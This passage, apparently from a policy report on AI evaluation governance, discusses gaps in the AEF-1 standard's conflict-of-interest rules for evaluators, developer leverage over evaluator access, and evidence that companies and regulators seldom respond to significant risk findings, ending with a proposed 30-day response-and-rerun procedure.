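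Evaluators' financial and career ties are harder to deal with than settings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps in this area. AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

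One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, yet METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR doesn't appear to have hidden the discussions, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about them. But a standard shouldn't rely on evaluators to disclose more than it requires.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who expects another invitation may accept a disputed setting. Rerunning the test in a second configuration would show how much a bad setting changed the score, but no similar check can show how the hope of an invitation changed what the evaluator wrote. Regulators could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access, so that a developer couldn't drop an evaluator for publishing an unwelcome result.

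### How companies respond

A right of reply helps readers only if companies use it, and the public record suggests they seldom answer fully. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

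Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the findings. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would be counted as not responding. It may also have a good security reason not to publicize a weakness. The researchers also had to judge which responses were proportionate, and a company might disagree with them.

Still, when a company fixes a problem without commenting publicly, outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted the result, disputed the settings or never read the report. The general assurances that four companies gave after GAO's tests have much the same weakness.

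Governments have done little to require responses to adverse findings. Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 such findings, and only one case involved binding action. The researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in the food, drug and transport industries.

Such a procedure could also cover settings. A regulator could give the developer 30 days to answer each significant finding, either by describing a testable fix or by naming the setting it disputes and publishing a rerun. Rerunning 120 questions is a small burden compared with a month of bad press, so a developer with a good objection would lose little, but one with a poor objection would have to publish a score that didn't support it.
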